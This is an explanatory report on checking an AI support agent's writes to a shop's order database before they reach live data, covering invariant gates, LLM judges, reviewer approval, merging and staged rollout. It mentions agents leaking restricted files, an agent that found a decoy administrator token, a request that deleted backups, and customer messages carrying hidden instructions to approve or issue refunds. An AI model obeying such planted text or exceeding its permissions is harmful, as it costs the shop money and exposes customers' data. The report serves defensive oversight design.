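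The test shows that the two refunds can't both stand, but not which one is wrong. The shop should send both to a reviewer. Keeping the earlier one automatically would favor whichever complaint came first.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) applies the same idea to office assistants that send email and share files. In its opening example, a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that HR has put there temporarily and that only HR and management may read. Neither the request nor the file's name reveals this, so the assistant shares all three. The company has recorded the restriction in a system the assistant doesn't see.

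Their system, Sentinel, keeps such facts in a graph of contacts, documents, projects and groups. Before the agent sends, shares or deletes something, Sentinel goes through these steps:

1. It translates the tool call into proposed changes to the graph, such as "this document flows to this person".
2. It makes a copy-on-write copy of the graph.
3. It applies the changes to the copy.
4. It checks seven invariants there, for example that every recipient is still an active contact.
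5. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

Wu and Gong write an invariant as

I(G′, M, S) → {⊤, ⊥, ?}

where G′ is the changed copy, M the proposed changes and S a record of the session so far. The invariant holds (⊤), fails (⊥) or remains undetermined (?) because the graph lacks a fact. Failing one of the four hard invariants blocks the action. Failing one of the three soft ones, or an undetermined result, leads to a request for clarification.

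The session record lets Sentinel catch harmful sequences of actions, even when the first steps are harmless. For example, an agent can harmlessly read a partner's overview document and then a confidential quarterly report. If it then emails the partner a summary of both, Sentinel links each document to the recipient, and the link from the report fails the check.

### How much Sentinel caught

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, wrote 120 cases to test Sentinel. In 60, the obvious action would break a policy that the agent couldn't see, and the other 60 were similar but harmless. The researchers ran five models on every case and had people review all 600 runs. The review changed 32 of the original labels because a model sometimes avoided the expected violation or committed an unexpected one.

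Without any policy in their instructions, the models broke the hidden policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs. When the prompt contained the general rules, the number fell to 122. The improvement varied widely between models, because a rule against sending restricted files helps little if nothing marks a file as restricted. The prompt also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised both numbers.

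Reviewers found 304 violations across the runs without policy rules. A simple filter that searched outgoing text for sums of money and words like "salary" caught 122 of them. Sentinel caught 267, with five false alarms, for an accuracy of 93% over 599 runs. Wu and Gong applied Sentinel to recordings of finished runs, but they also simulated checking each call before it took effect and got the same decisions.

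These results depend on a graph in which the benchmark's designers had included every relevant fact. In a separate experiment, which used its own scoring and started at 100%, the team removed contacts and documents at random. Sentinel caught 87% of the violations on average when 90% of the contacts and documents were left, and 52% when half were left. Removing one well-connected outside contact lowered the detection rate by 23 percentage points.

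A shop has the same weakness wherever its copy is incomplete. If staff sometimes refund customers in cash at a market stall and record the refunds only in a notebook, the invariant on order 1088 will be checked against the wrong total and pass. Before relying on a state check, someone should ask where else the shop records the facts that the check uses. Finding those records may improve the gate more than writing another invariant.

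### When an undetermined result counts as refusal

Ten of Sentinel's 37 misses were violations for which it had asked for clarification. Wu and Gong counted them as misses because a user could still have let the action through. If Sentinel had refused every action it asked about, it would have missed 27. It is unclear how many harmless actions it would also have refused, because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of how Wu and Gong scored requests for clarification on harmless actions.

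The shop's gate may return an undetermined result because a check crashes or times out, two rules conflict, or a fact is missing, such as the customer's loyalty points, which the shop never copied. None of these shows that the change is wrong, so the gate should send it to a reviewer while there is time. It must never pass the change on its own. A lakeFS hook that starts an Airflow job breaks this rule because lakeFS goes ahead before the job returns a result. But if lakeFS can't read a rule file, it fails the run, which is the safe choice.

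The undetermined result becomes a refusal in three situations:

- Nobody has settled it by the deadline.
- The change would release a payment or an email, and the reviewer can't find the missing fact.
- The check that failed is the one that protects against a serious loss, such as the test that refunds don't exceed payments.

A named reviewer may accept some uncertainty about the address on an order that hasn't shipped, because staff can still correct the address. But clicking "approve" doesn't supply a missing fact, so the form should include a field for what the reviewer checked, such as "phoned the customer, address confirmed". If the field is empty, the result should stay undetermined.

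As with an expired trial, the complaint behind a refused write stays open for a clerk.

### Notes that the agent wants to keep

The shop discards the agent's notes after a first trial, but it may later want a gate for them too. Checking a note is harder than checking a refund, because no complaint or payment record can show whether a general lesson is true.

Repetition is a poor test of whether a claim is true. Suppose the agent notes after five complaints that refunds take two days to arrive. If it took this from the same outdated help page each time, it has only one source. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built GovMem to detect this. It collects similar observations into a candidate memory, checks whether they share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, and counts dependent observations together. It then looks for contrary evidence and for limits on where the claim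 applies before promoting the candidate, rejecting it or sending it to a person.

The team tested GovMem on 120 candidates from its own projects, which people had labelled, and compared it with a simpler rule that looked only at the number of sources and the scope of the claim. *False promotion* is the share of promoted memories that were unsafe to keep:

| | Simpler rule | GovMem |
|---|---|---|
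| False promotion, all 120 candidates | 0.371 | 0.032 |
| False promotion, 35 held-out candidates | 0.400 | 0.111 |
| Share sent to a person | 0.042 | 0.692 |
| Share of good memories promoted automatically | 0.985 | 0.448 |

The held-out candidates, which the team had set aside during development, are the better guide to new data. There are so few of them that GovMem's true rate of false promotion on them could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.375, a range that overlaps with the simpler rule's. GovMem also gets most of its safety by asking people about more than two thirds of the candidates. Qi and colleagues concede that it doesn't beat a cruder policy, which sends every candidate with dependent evidence to a person and applies the simpler rule to the rest. That policy had nearly the same rate of false promotion (0.033), needed people for only 49% of the candidates, and promoted 88% of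 the good memories by itself.

A harder test used memories from public runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The team picked 133 candidates that mattered most, including 72 that GovMem's method would have promoted and 11 that had passed a further verification check. Human reviewers found none of the 133 safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed the verification check, and marked 19 for further review. The supposed evidence for those 11 was usually standard output from a testing tool, warnings, or lists of files, none of which confirmed the claim. This shows that a gate can wrongly count the presence of test output as a passed test. Because the team chose difficult and suspicious cases, the result doesn't mean that agents never learn anything worth keeping.

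The shop can make the same mistake with order rows. If the agent and two helper agents agree on 5 Station Road, but all three read the same email with a typing error, the gate should count their agreement as only one piece of evidence for the address.

### A language model as judge

The shop could have another language model check whether each change fits its complaint. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 on the same 120 candidates. The judge promoted 72 memories, of which about seven were unsafe, and sent 45 to people. GovMem promoted 31, of which one was unsafe. The judge saved a lot of human work and kept nearly all the good memories, but its rate of false promotion was roughly three times GovMem's. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, and an unsafe refund loses money immediately.

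Judges of this kind also have well-known biases towards longer answers, the option they read first, and text written by their own model. An agent that writes three confident paragraphs about why a refund is due may persuade the judge more than one that writes a single correct sentence.

The shop can reduce these effects by giving the judge the customer's complaint and the proposed row but not the agent's explanation, and by asking a narrow question, such as which address the customer wants. If the judge compares two addresses, the shop can ask twice with the order swapped and treat the result as undetermined if the answers differ. A model from another company is less likely to miss the same errors as the agent, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Before the trial, staff should test the judge on old complaints whose correct outcomes they know, with some wrong refunds included.

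A customer can still write in the complaint that any reviewer should approve £200, and the judge will read it. The judge should therefore be able to send a change to a person or move it up the queue, but never to approve a change that has failed a rule or that the shop's policy reserves for people.

### Binding an approval to what the reviewer saw

A reviewer approves the set at 11:00. If someone then alters one refund from £30 to £300, the approval must not cover it. It should therefore contain:

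- the checksum of the change set
- the base version and the version of the rules that ran
- the reviewer's name
- the time at which the approval ends

Just before writing to the live system, the applier recomputes the checksum and stops if the checksum has changed. It also marks the approval as used so that nobody can apply the same set twice.

The approval should expire no later than the data, which in the shop's trial means Thursday at 17:00. For payments, a one-hour approval may be better, because a clerk could refund the same customer while a longer one is still valid.

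If the reviewer rejects three complaints, the remaining writes form a new set with a new checksum. The gate has to run the rules and state tests again on this set, because removing a write can break something that depended on it. For example, a complaint might stay closed even though the reviewer rejected its refund. The shop can also give each complaint its own checksum, so that a late correction to one complaint cancels only that complaint's approval and the gate repeats only the tests that cover the whole set.

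What the reviewer sees matters as much as what the approval covers. A list of 52 changed rows is accurate but hard to judge. The screen should show what will happen:

| Changed row | Consequence to show the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Order 1041, new delivery address | the parcel will go to 3 Station Road, next to the customer's message asking for this |
| Order 1057, deleted | the warehouse won't send it, and no payment is attached |
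| Order 1072, refund of £30 | £30 goes back to the customer's card, total refunds on the order rise from £0 to £30, and an email tells her so |

Above the list, the screen can show the total of all refunds, the number of customers who will be emailed, and any orders close to a limit. It should also show facts that reviewers are unlikely to know. In Wu and Gong's onboarding example, asking the user to confirm the share would have achieved little, because the user didn't know either that one of the files was restricted. A line saying "only HR and management may read this file" would have helped.

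### Reviewers who approve by habit

A reviewer who has seen 30 correct addresses may not read the 31st. Wu and Gong argue that frequent requests for confirmation encourage mindless approval, though they didn't measure this. The volume of changes to review is growing. Sheng and colleagues report up to hundreds of thousands of new branches a week on Bauplan, and expect verification to become the bottleneck if people have to review every analysis before a merge.

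Qi and colleagues measured how often careful reviewers agree. Two people independently labelled the 133 memories as safe, unsafe or in need of review, and they gave the same label in 78 cases (58.6%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and would be 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.208. Most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious memory or look into it further, and no memory was labelled safe by both reviewers. The low agreement therefore doesn't mean that the reviewers approved bad memories, but it suggests that the outcome in unclear cases depends on who reviews them, even when that person is attentive.

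The shop can check whether a reviewer is approving changes out of habit by adding a few wrong ones to the review list, such as a refund to the wrong customer. These planted errors appear on the reviewer's screen but are not in the frozen change set, so the applier can't promote them even if the reviewer approves them. By the same formula used for clean leak tests, a reviewer who catches all five planted errors may still miss up to 45% of such errors. Catching all 50 over several trials lowers that limit to about 6%.

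It also helps to give reviewers less to approve. If the fixed rules and a comparison with the customer's own account page already confirm 25 of the 40 address changes, reviewers can check a random sample of those and spend their time on the other 15 and the refunds. In a first trial, they should still check everything, because nobody yet knows how good the rules are. For the riskiest items, the shop can hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has read the complaint and entered the address or amount that seems right. The reviewer then sees whether the two answers match. This takes longer than clicking a button, but the reviewer has to read the complaint to do it.

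A write that nobody has reviewed must never count as approved. If the reviewer goes home at 15:00 with ten complaints left, the trial's writes for those ten expire at 17:00 and the complaints return to the clerks.

### Recording the decision

By the time a customer asks in December why she received £30, the shop will have deleted the copy, so it needs a record that explains the decision without it. For each complaint, the record should contain the old and new values, the result of every check, the approval with its checksum, and what the applier actually did. It should also include rejected and expired changes, with the reason for each, because they show what the gate stopped and will help the shop judge the agent's overall reliability.

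Some tools already keep part of this record. lakeFS stores a log for each hook and a manifest with the results of each run. GitHub logs network traffic, model requests and tool calls at every boundary between trusted and untrusted parts, so that engineers can reconstruct what an agent did. The shop should keep its record where neither the agent nor the applier can change old entries. The record also needs a deletion date because it contains customers' addresses and complaints.

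## Merging approved writes into live data

By Thursday the reviewers have approved most of the agent's writes, but clerks, customers and warehouse staff have been changing the live database since Monday. The shop can replace the live data with the copy, merge the two sets of changes, or replay the agent's operations on the current live data. Merging is usually the right choice for 52 rows in a busy shop, with replay for any writes that don't merge.

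### Replacing live data with the copy

*Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production* (Longoria, 2025) describes how Neon's customers move tested changes into the live database. They take a snapshot of the live database as a backup, take another of the tested branch, and restore the tested branch's snapshot over the live database. Programs keep the same connection string and lose their connections briefly, usually for milliseconds.

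Longoria warns that production loses any writes made after the first snapshot. The shop would lose more than that, because its copy has received nothing from the live system since Monday at 09:00. At 140 orders a day, the shop would lose more than 400 orders to gain 52 rows. Staff could recover the orders from the snapshot, but they would then have to do the merge they had tried to avoid. The replacement would also put the masked phone numbers and the payment company's test key into the live system.

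Replacement is reasonable when nobody needs the live writes made during the trial, such as when the live database is read-only. Neon's *Move changes from a branch to production* also describes a cutover in which the owner pauses writes and redirects programs to the tested branch. The shop would have to start that pause on Monday, when it makes the copy, because a pause on Thursday wouldn't save the orders from earlier in the week. The folder of reply templates is a better candidate for replacement, as long as the staff haven't edited it since Monday.

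### Merging the differences

A *three-way merge* compares both current versions with the base version, which shows which side changed what. For a single cell, meaning one column of one row, let b be the base value, t the trial value and l the live value:

- If t = b, the agent didn't change the cell, so l stays.
- If l = b, nobody changed the live cell, so t replaces it.
- If t = l, both sides made the same change, and either value will do.
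- In all other cases, the two sides conflict.

DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) gives an example in which one change edits a state's population and another edits its capital. The merged row keeps both changes, but comparing whole rows would have produced a conflict.

Suppose that only one of the shop's 40 changed orders, order 1041, has also changed in the live system. On Wednesday the customer phoned a clerk with a third address, and the warehouse packed the parcel:

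| Order 1041 | Base, Monday | Trial | Live, Thursday | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | 8 Mill Lane | 3 Station Road | 12 Castle Street | conflict |
| Status | paid | paid | packed | packed |

The shop can refuse the agent's change, prefer one side or ask someone. If it refuses, the address stays 12 Castle Street and the whole complaint goes back to a clerk, along with the agent's unsent email promising delivery to 3 Station Road.

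Preferring one side is quicker, and several products automate it. Dolt offers "ours" or "theirs", and "ours" means the live value when the shop merges the trial into the live branch. MatrixOne's *Branch Management Guide* describes options to skip conflicts or accept the branch's values. Keeping the live value preserves the clerk's work, but the shop still has to stop the agent's email. Preferring the trial value makes sense only for data that the agent maintains and staff shouldn't edit.

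The shop should ask a clerk about this address, because the newer value is probably right but a mistake would send the parcel to the wrong house. The clerk needs to see all three values, with the time and author of each change. If nobody can decide before the deadline, the shop refuses the change.

Dolt stores each conflict in a table with the base, "our" and "their" values side by side. According to DoltHub, Dolt by default rolls back any attempt to commit while conflicts remain. DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025) introduced a way to list conflicts before starting the merge. The shop could then learn about order 1041 on Thursday morning, while the reviewers are still at work.

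Merging by cell can also combine values that don't belong together. If the warehouse had shipped order 1041 to 8 Mill Lane and nobody had phoned, the agent's new address and the status "shipped" would merge without a conflict. The order would then show an address the parcel never went to. To prevent this, the shop can treat the address and status as one unit, so that a change to either conflicts with a change to the other.

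Some tools compare only the two current versions. *Data changes*, from the web-hosting company Netlify, describes a tool that lists the rows where a branch differs from production and lets the user tick the ones to apply. Because the tool has no base version, it would list every order that a clerk has changed since Monday as "modified", and ticking one would overwrite the clerk's value with Monday's. The tool also never deletes production rows, so the duplicate order 1057 would stay in production.

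### Replaying the agent's operations

Replay repeats the agent's actions on the live data instead of copying over the resulting values. Suppose the agent may also reserve replacements for broken goods. The shop had 10 jugs on Monday. The agent reserved one in the copy, leaving 9, while customers bought three in the live system, leaving 7. A three-way merge reports a conflict between 9 and 7, but repeating "reserve one jug" on the live data gives the correct count, 6. DoltHub's *Conflicts* likewise suggests redoing changes on the latest version as an alternative to resolving conflicts.

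Replaying the approved operations is defensible when each one has explicit preconditions and the shop checks the new result. "Refund the jug" is safe to replay only if the customer's payment still stands and nobody has already refunded her. The shop should replay the operations on a fresh copy of Thursday's data and put the result through the gate, because the reviewers approved a different state.

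Giving the complaint back to the language model counts as a new trial, since the model may produce different writes. For three or four conflicting complaints, a short new trial may still take less time than working out how to replay the old operations.

### Two refunds that don't conflict

A customer paid £100 for order 1120. On Tuesday the agent adds a £60 refund in the copy. On Wednesday a clerk, who can't see the copy, adds a £60 refund in the live system. The refunds are separate rows with different numbers, and neither side has changed the order itself. A row-by-row merge therefore finds no conflict and keeps both:

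| State | Refunds | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | £60 | £100 | valid |
| Live | £60 | £100 | valid |
| Merged | £120 | £100 | £20 too much |

The gate's earlier test passed because it ran on Monday's data plus the agent's writes, where the clerk's refund didn't exist.

This fault is *write skew*, which Berenson and colleagues described in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (1995). Two transactions read overlapping data, and each makes a change that is valid given what it read. They write to different places, so neither overwrites the other, but together the changes break a rule. In the shop's case, both sides add rows instead of changing existing ones.

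Write skew can occur under *snapshot isolation*, a common way for databases to separate transactions. Each transaction reads the data as they were when it began, and the database rejects it only if another transaction has since changed a row that it also changed. The trial works like a transaction of this kind that lasts three days.

*Zeta-Lite* reports tests of a check for conflicting writes to the same row. In each of 5,000 rounds, two overlapping transactions updated the same row, and the database rejected one of them. In another test, eight transactions at a time wrote to different rows, and all 40,000 commits succeeded. That is the right outcome when the rows are unrelated, but the check would also accept two refunds for the same order if they were written to different rows.

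### Checking what the agent read

*Optimistic concurrency control*, which Kung and Robinson proposed in 1981, divides a transaction into three phases. The transaction first reads data and makes its changes privately. The database then validates the transaction by checking whether another transaction has since changed the data it read. The changes take effect only if validation succeeds. A trial on a shadow copy already has the private phase and the final write, so the shop needs to add validation.

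For each complaint the condition is

R ∩ W = ∅

where R is everything the agent read while handling the complaint and W is everything that has changed in the live system since Monday at 09:00. The symbol ∅ means that the two sets have nothing in common.

R has to include the agent's queries as well as the rows they returned. The agent looked up refunds for order 1120 and found none, so a list of rows would be empty and could never match a later change. The runtime should record the query and its result, "refunds for order 1120: none". When the applier runs the query again on Thursday, it finds the clerk's £60 refund and holds the complaint for a reviewer.

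The check produces false alarms if the agent reads more than it needs. If an agent lists every open order before each decision, the check treats that decision as depending on thousands of rows, and some of them will have changed by Thursday. Narrow tools, such as one that returns a single order with its payments and refunds, reduce the problem. The shop can also ignore columns that don't affect the decision, such as the courier reference when the agent is issuing a refund, but a new refund on the order must still hold up the write.

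The shop should also check its invariants on the merged state. The rule that refunds can't exceed payments catches the extra £20 even if the runtime failed to log the agent's query. The read check covers cases nobody has written a rule for, such as a clerk's new note that the customer wants a replacement instead of a refund.

Both checks have to happen in the transaction that applies the changes, or a clerk could add another refund between the check and the write. PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, serializable, detects write skew only if all the transactions involved use it, including those of the clerks' program. Alternatively, the applier and the clerks' program can both lock the order row before adding a refund, so one waits for the other.

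### Accepting only part of a trial

Some rejected writes affect other parts of the trial. For example, on Tuesday a customer says she has sent back a coat, order 1130. The agent marks the order as "returned" and adds a £45 refund. On Wednesday her husband writes about order 1131, a second order for the same coat, which a clerk has put on hold. The agent sees that the first order is marked "returned" and changes the second to "ready to ship".

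A reviewer finds that the first coat never arrived and rejects the status "returned". The shop then has to reject the refund, its payment and the email about it, as well as the change to order 1131, which belongs to another complaint and looks harmless on its own. The rule is to reject every write that relied on a rejected one, then every write that relied on those, until there are no more.

The runtime's record of reads identifies dependencies between complaints. Within one conversation, everything after a rejected write or a simulated reply counts as dependent on it. A dependent change may still be right for another reason, in which case a clerk can approve it again on new evidence or enter it directly.

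Database constraints catch only some of these errors. If the shop accepts a refund row but rejects the new order it refers to, the refund violates a foreign key constraint. DoltHub notes that a merge can produce such violations even after someone has resolved all the conflicts, and that Dolt blocks the commit until the violations are gone. But the refund for order 1130 refers to an order that exists, so it violates no foreign key constraint. Netlify's tick boxes allow the same kind of error, since a user can tick the refund and leave out the status that justified it.

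### Changes to the structure

If the agent may add or change columns, the shop promotes changes to the table structure before changes to the rows. Netlify's tool enforces this order by blocking row changes to a table until its columns match those in production.

The usual method is a migration script, which developers can test on a branch before running it on the live database. Changing something that existing programs depend on takes several migrations. Prisma's *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database* describes replacing an old name column with a new one in five steps. Three change the database structure, and two change only the programs that use it. The steps go to production in the tested order, and each has to finish before the next begins. The last step removes the old column, so no program loses data it still needs.

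Table structures can conflict too. In Dolt, two branches conflict if one modifies a column that the other deletes, or if both add a column with the same name but different types. They merge cleanly if both delete the same column. Resolving a conflict automatically is dangerous during a promotion because, as DoltHub warns, choosing a side takes the whole table from that side, including the data. If the shop chose the trial's side to keep one new column, the merged orders table would lack every order since Monday. The shop should write a migration by hand instead.

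### Identifiers that collide

A separate copy has its own counter for new rows. This avoids the leak described earlier, but the copy and the live system can give the same number to different rows, which then conflict at promotion. If the last refund on Monday was number 5000, the agent's first refund in the copy and the clerk's next refund in the live system will both be number 5001, though they belong to different customers.

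Netlify warns that its comparison can't distinguish two new refunds with the same ID from one refund that somebody edited, and that applying the "modified" row would overwrite the live one. A three-way merge detects the collision because Monday's base contains no refund 5001, so both rows must be new.

For new tables, Netlify recommends UUIDs, long random identifiers that are extremely unlikely to match. A shop that already uses numbers can start the copy's counter at, say, 9,000,000. Or it can let the live database assign a new number at promotion, as long as the applier replaces the old number in every waiting payment, email and note. The applier shouldn't insert the agent's original numbers into the ordinary range. PostgreSQL's counter doesn't advance when a program supplies its own number, so a clerk's later refund could fail because its number is already taken.

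### Promoting several trials

Suppose a second agent, which handles late deliveries, has worked on its own copy since Monday. Once the shop promotes the first trial, it has to merge the second agent's writes into live data that already include the first agent's. If both agents refunded £60 on the same £100 order, each trial would pass a check against Thursday morning's live data, and the shop would again pay out £120.

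The applier should therefore promote one trial at a time and rerun the read and invariant checks after each promotion. BranchFS's first-commit-wins rule would prevent the double refund by discarding the whole second trial, but that wastes good work when the two trials mostly concern different orders. The shop should promote the trial with the earliest deadline first, unless one trial's structural changes must be applied before another's rows.

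*Zeta-Lite* has a command that moves a branch's starting point forward to the latest live data and keeps the branch's own writes. This makes the second copy current, but the agent made its decisions on the old data, so the checks are still necessary. Supabase's *Troubleshooting* describes a similar problem with table definitions, which become outdated on the other branches once one branch goes live. Developers then have to bring in the production changes and make sure their own migrations have later timestamps, because Supabase runs migrations in timestamp order.

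### What current products can merge

Product descriptions are a poor guide here because "merge" and "Git-style" have several meanings. The documentation describes the following:

| Product | Merges changed rows? | How changes reach the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Dolt | yes, by cell | merge with conflict tables |
| MatrixOne | yes, by table | merge that skips conflicts or accepts the branch's values |
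| Zeta-Lite | yes | merge of rows and table definitions |
| Netlify Database | partly | copies selected new and changed rows, without a base version |
| Neon | no | migrations, copied rows or replacement |
| Lakebase | no | migrations |
| Supabase | no | migrations, settings and server functions |

*Zeta-Lite* describes a check for conflicting writes between transactions but not between a branch and the main database, so a builder should test a merge like the one for order 1041 before relying on it. The BranchBench paper is inconsistent about which systems support merging. Its feature table lists TigerData and Xata as supporting it, but in the text Ang and colleagues write that only Dolt provides it as a first-class operation.

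Neon says it doesn't merge diverged branches. In its guide, it suggests recovering work already done on a branch by connecting the live database to the branch and copying rows with SQL. In the guide's example, the branch's value overwrites the live one whenever a row exists in both. For order 1041, that would replace 12 Castle Street with 3 Station Road without warning. The shop can prevent this by changing the live address only if it is still 8 Mill Lane. If the command changes no row, the applier has found a conflict.

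Longoria goes further, writing that there is no safe way to merge two diverged database states. Dolt can merge rows and report direct conflicts, but the two £60 refunds support a narrower version of her claim, that a merge without conflicts may still produce invalid data.

Lakebase's branch reset copies only from parent to child, and Databricks recommends migration tools for the other direction. In *Promoting changes from dev branch to production*, a post on the company's forum, Sega2 asked how to merge a branch, and a Databricks employee replied that there was no merge operation. The employee had drafted the reply with an AI agent, but the documentation supports it. Databricks' *Lakebase release notes*, which run to late November 2026, also list no merge operation. The confusion is understandable because Pierce, in *Database Branching in Postgres*, advertises "Git-style workflows" but describes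 branches that users discard.

Supabase has a merge command, but its *Troubleshooting* page says that data don't move between branches. According to *Branching via the dashboard*, dashboard merges include only table definitions in the main schema and functions that run on Supabase's servers. *Branching* says that a merge runs in steps and skips any that depend on a failed step. The merge applies settings before migrations, so a failed migration could leave new settings in place without the tables they were meant for.

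### Applying the changes

On an ordinary PostgreSQL database, the shop can write its own applier for a few dozen rows. For each complaint, the applier does the following in one transaction:

1. Lock the affected order rows, and confirm that the approval is valid and the complaint hasn't expired.
2. Compare the live values with the base values, and repeat the agent's relevant queries.
3. Save the current live values in an undo table.
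4. Write the approved changes.
5. Run the invariants on the result and commit, or roll everything back if one fails.

Complaints, like payments, normally go through separately, but those that depend on each other, such as the two about the coats, should share a transaction. Two changes that are valid only together should also share one. The payments and emails go out after the commit, under the release rules described earlier.

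The undo table must contain Thursday's live values, not Monday's. If the clerk settles the conflict over order 1041 in favour of 3 Station Road, undoing that decision should restore Thursday's address, 12 Castle Street. Restoring Monday's address, 8 Mill Lane, would send the parcel to an address already known to be out of date.

### Observation and undo

Some errors appear only after promotion. A refund total that doesn't match the payment company's records may show up the same evening, while a wrong address may not show up until the courier returns the parcel a week later. The shop should therefore choose an observation period that covers its slowest deliveries, perhaps two weeks. A named person watches for returned parcels, reopened complaints and promoted rows that staff have had to correct. It also helps to promote five complaints first and check them on the warehouse's screens before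 promoting the rest.

If an address turns out to be wrong, the shop restores the saved value only if the live row still contains the value the trial wrote. Otherwise somebody has changed the row since, and undoing the promotion would overwrite that change. The dependency links also apply to reversals, so reversing the status of order 1130 means rechecking the refund and order 1131. Neither the undo table nor a backup can bring back money that has left the account or a parcel that is on its way.

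Restoring the entire database suits only severe damage that staff notice within minutes. If the shop restored Thursday's snapshot on Saturday, it would lose all the orders since then, just as it would in a replacement. When staff discover damage later, it's better to open the old state beside the live database and copy back the original versions of the damaged rows. In an example from Databricks, someone deletes a table at 10:23, and users can recover it by making a branch from 10:22.

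Neon keeps its snapshots, and the backup branch it creates after a restore, in its own storage. These make recovery quick, but they don't help if someone deletes the whole project or the provider loses the data. Databricks says Lakebase users have seven days to recover a deleted project, but that also depends on the same provider. People can also destroy a recovery source by accident. Neon's *Reset from parent* warns that resetting a branch overwrites it completely and leaves no backup, so a clerk who "refreshes" the trial's branch erases the agent's original writes.

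Before promotion, the shop should export a full backup to a separate account, so that a single mistaken request like the one at PocketOS can't delete both the backup and the live data. Someone should then test a restore, as before the trial. After each batch, the shop should copy the undo table to the same account. The applier should be allowed to add files there but not change or delete them.

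## Deciding when an agent may write to live data directly

On Thursday, the shop could check each write before promoting it. To let the agent write directly to the order database, the shop has to predict how often the agent will make mistakes on future complaints, and how serious they will be.

### GitHub's ladder

In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, the company advises users of Agentic Workflows to give an agent more freedom in four steps. GitHub (2026) opened the service as a public preview only in June, and the guidance doesn't include results from its use. For the shop, the steps would look like this:

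| Step | What the agent does | What should be true before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | reads complaints and recommends what to do | clerks find the recommendations sensible |
| Staged | proposes exact writes, which nobody applies | the addresses and amounts are right |
| Shadow evaluation | writes to a copy | the writes work, with the right permissions and no duplicates |
| Direct writes | changes live data | |

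According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent completes its work in the second step, but the service skips every write and shows a detailed preview instead. A preview is enough if the main worry is the agent's judgment. But the agent can't build on a write that wasn't stored, and a preview doesn't reveal whether two runs would interfere with each other. Shadow evaluation, which the shop used in its three-day trial, addresses both problems.

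An agent can be on different steps for different kinds of write. GitHub's service can preview one type of output while the others take effect, so the shop could let the agent add internal notes to live orders while still only previewing its refunds.

The shop needs a fair record of both the agent's and the clerks' decisions to compare them. GitHub recommends saving each agent decision when it is made, rather than reconstructing it later from logs, and recording who or what made each later correction. If a clerk saw the agent's suggested address before choosing the same one, their agreement is weak evidence that the address is right.

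The guidance has no rule for moving an agent back down, so the shop has to write its own.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a run is one complaint, handled from start to finish, and a failure is a write that would have harmed a customer or the shop. The formula from the leak tests, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), then gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. From about 30 runs upwards, the bound is close to 3/n. The last column of the table shows what the bound would mean for a large retailer that handles 1,000 complaints a day:

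| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
| 12 | 22% | 221 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 72 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The shop's trial had 12 refunds and 40 order changes. Even if all 12 refunds had been right, the agent could still get more than one refund in five wrong. At four refunds a day, the shop would need 75 days of trials to collect 300.

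One failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The shop should define failure before the trial, because later it will be tempted to excuse a failure that would require more runs.

The number of clean runs needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through a case in which trusting an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If failure rates of 1% and 0.5% seem equally likely beforehand, it takes 915 clean runs to justify going ahead. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes about ten times as many.

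### What weakens the bound

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh, independent draw from the work the agent will do later. Real complaints come in groups. If a faulty batch of jugs brings in ten near-identical complaints, the agent will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. Kaur gives a standard correction,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely the outcomes within a group agree, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a ρ of only 0.1, 300 runs are worth about 158, and the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model that includes the grouping. Repeating the same complaint is the extreme case. The trial command in GitHub's *TrialOps* can run a workflow several times to test its consistency, but a hundred repeats of three complaints reveal little about a fourth.

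Repeating the trial until a batch passes also weakens the bound. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of completing a batch of 300 without a failure. Suppose the shop adjusts the prompt after each batch that contains a failure, then runs another. If the adjustments make no difference, the chance that at least one of ten batches has no failures is about 40%. The shop should fix the number of runs and batches in advance, and report the batches that failed along with the one that passed.

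A similar problem arises if the shop uses one set of results to choose between several rules, such as limits of £10, £20, £50, £100 or £200 on the refunds an agent may issue alone. One of the limits may look safe by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk of error among the five limits, so that each needs 459 clean runs instead of 299. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for making this choice. Experts check answers from a pilot, and the method uses those checks to test all the candidate rules together. Of the rules that pass, it picks the one that releases the most answers without review, while limiting the risk that too many of the released answers are wrong.

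A new model or prompt makes the old record much less relevant, as the loss of the developer's database in July suggests. The shop should pin the model's version if the provider allows it, and restart the count after any change.

The shop can still compare the two versions with little effort. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on computer networks, replays the same faults through different interfaces and looks at those that caused damage with one interface but not another. The shop could give 300 old complaints to both versions of its agent. If the versions' results differ on ten complaints and the new version does worse on nine of them, that is strong evidence against the change, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

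### Testing for rare, severe failures

If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 complaints, there is a 97% chance that 300 runs won't include it. Running more ordinary complaints is a hopeless way to find such a fault. The shop should create the conditions under which it is likely to occur:

- a complaint with such a long history that the runtime has to shorten the conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox
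- a failed login next to a decoy administrator's token, like the one the PocketOS agent found
- a customer's message with hidden instructions to refund £500
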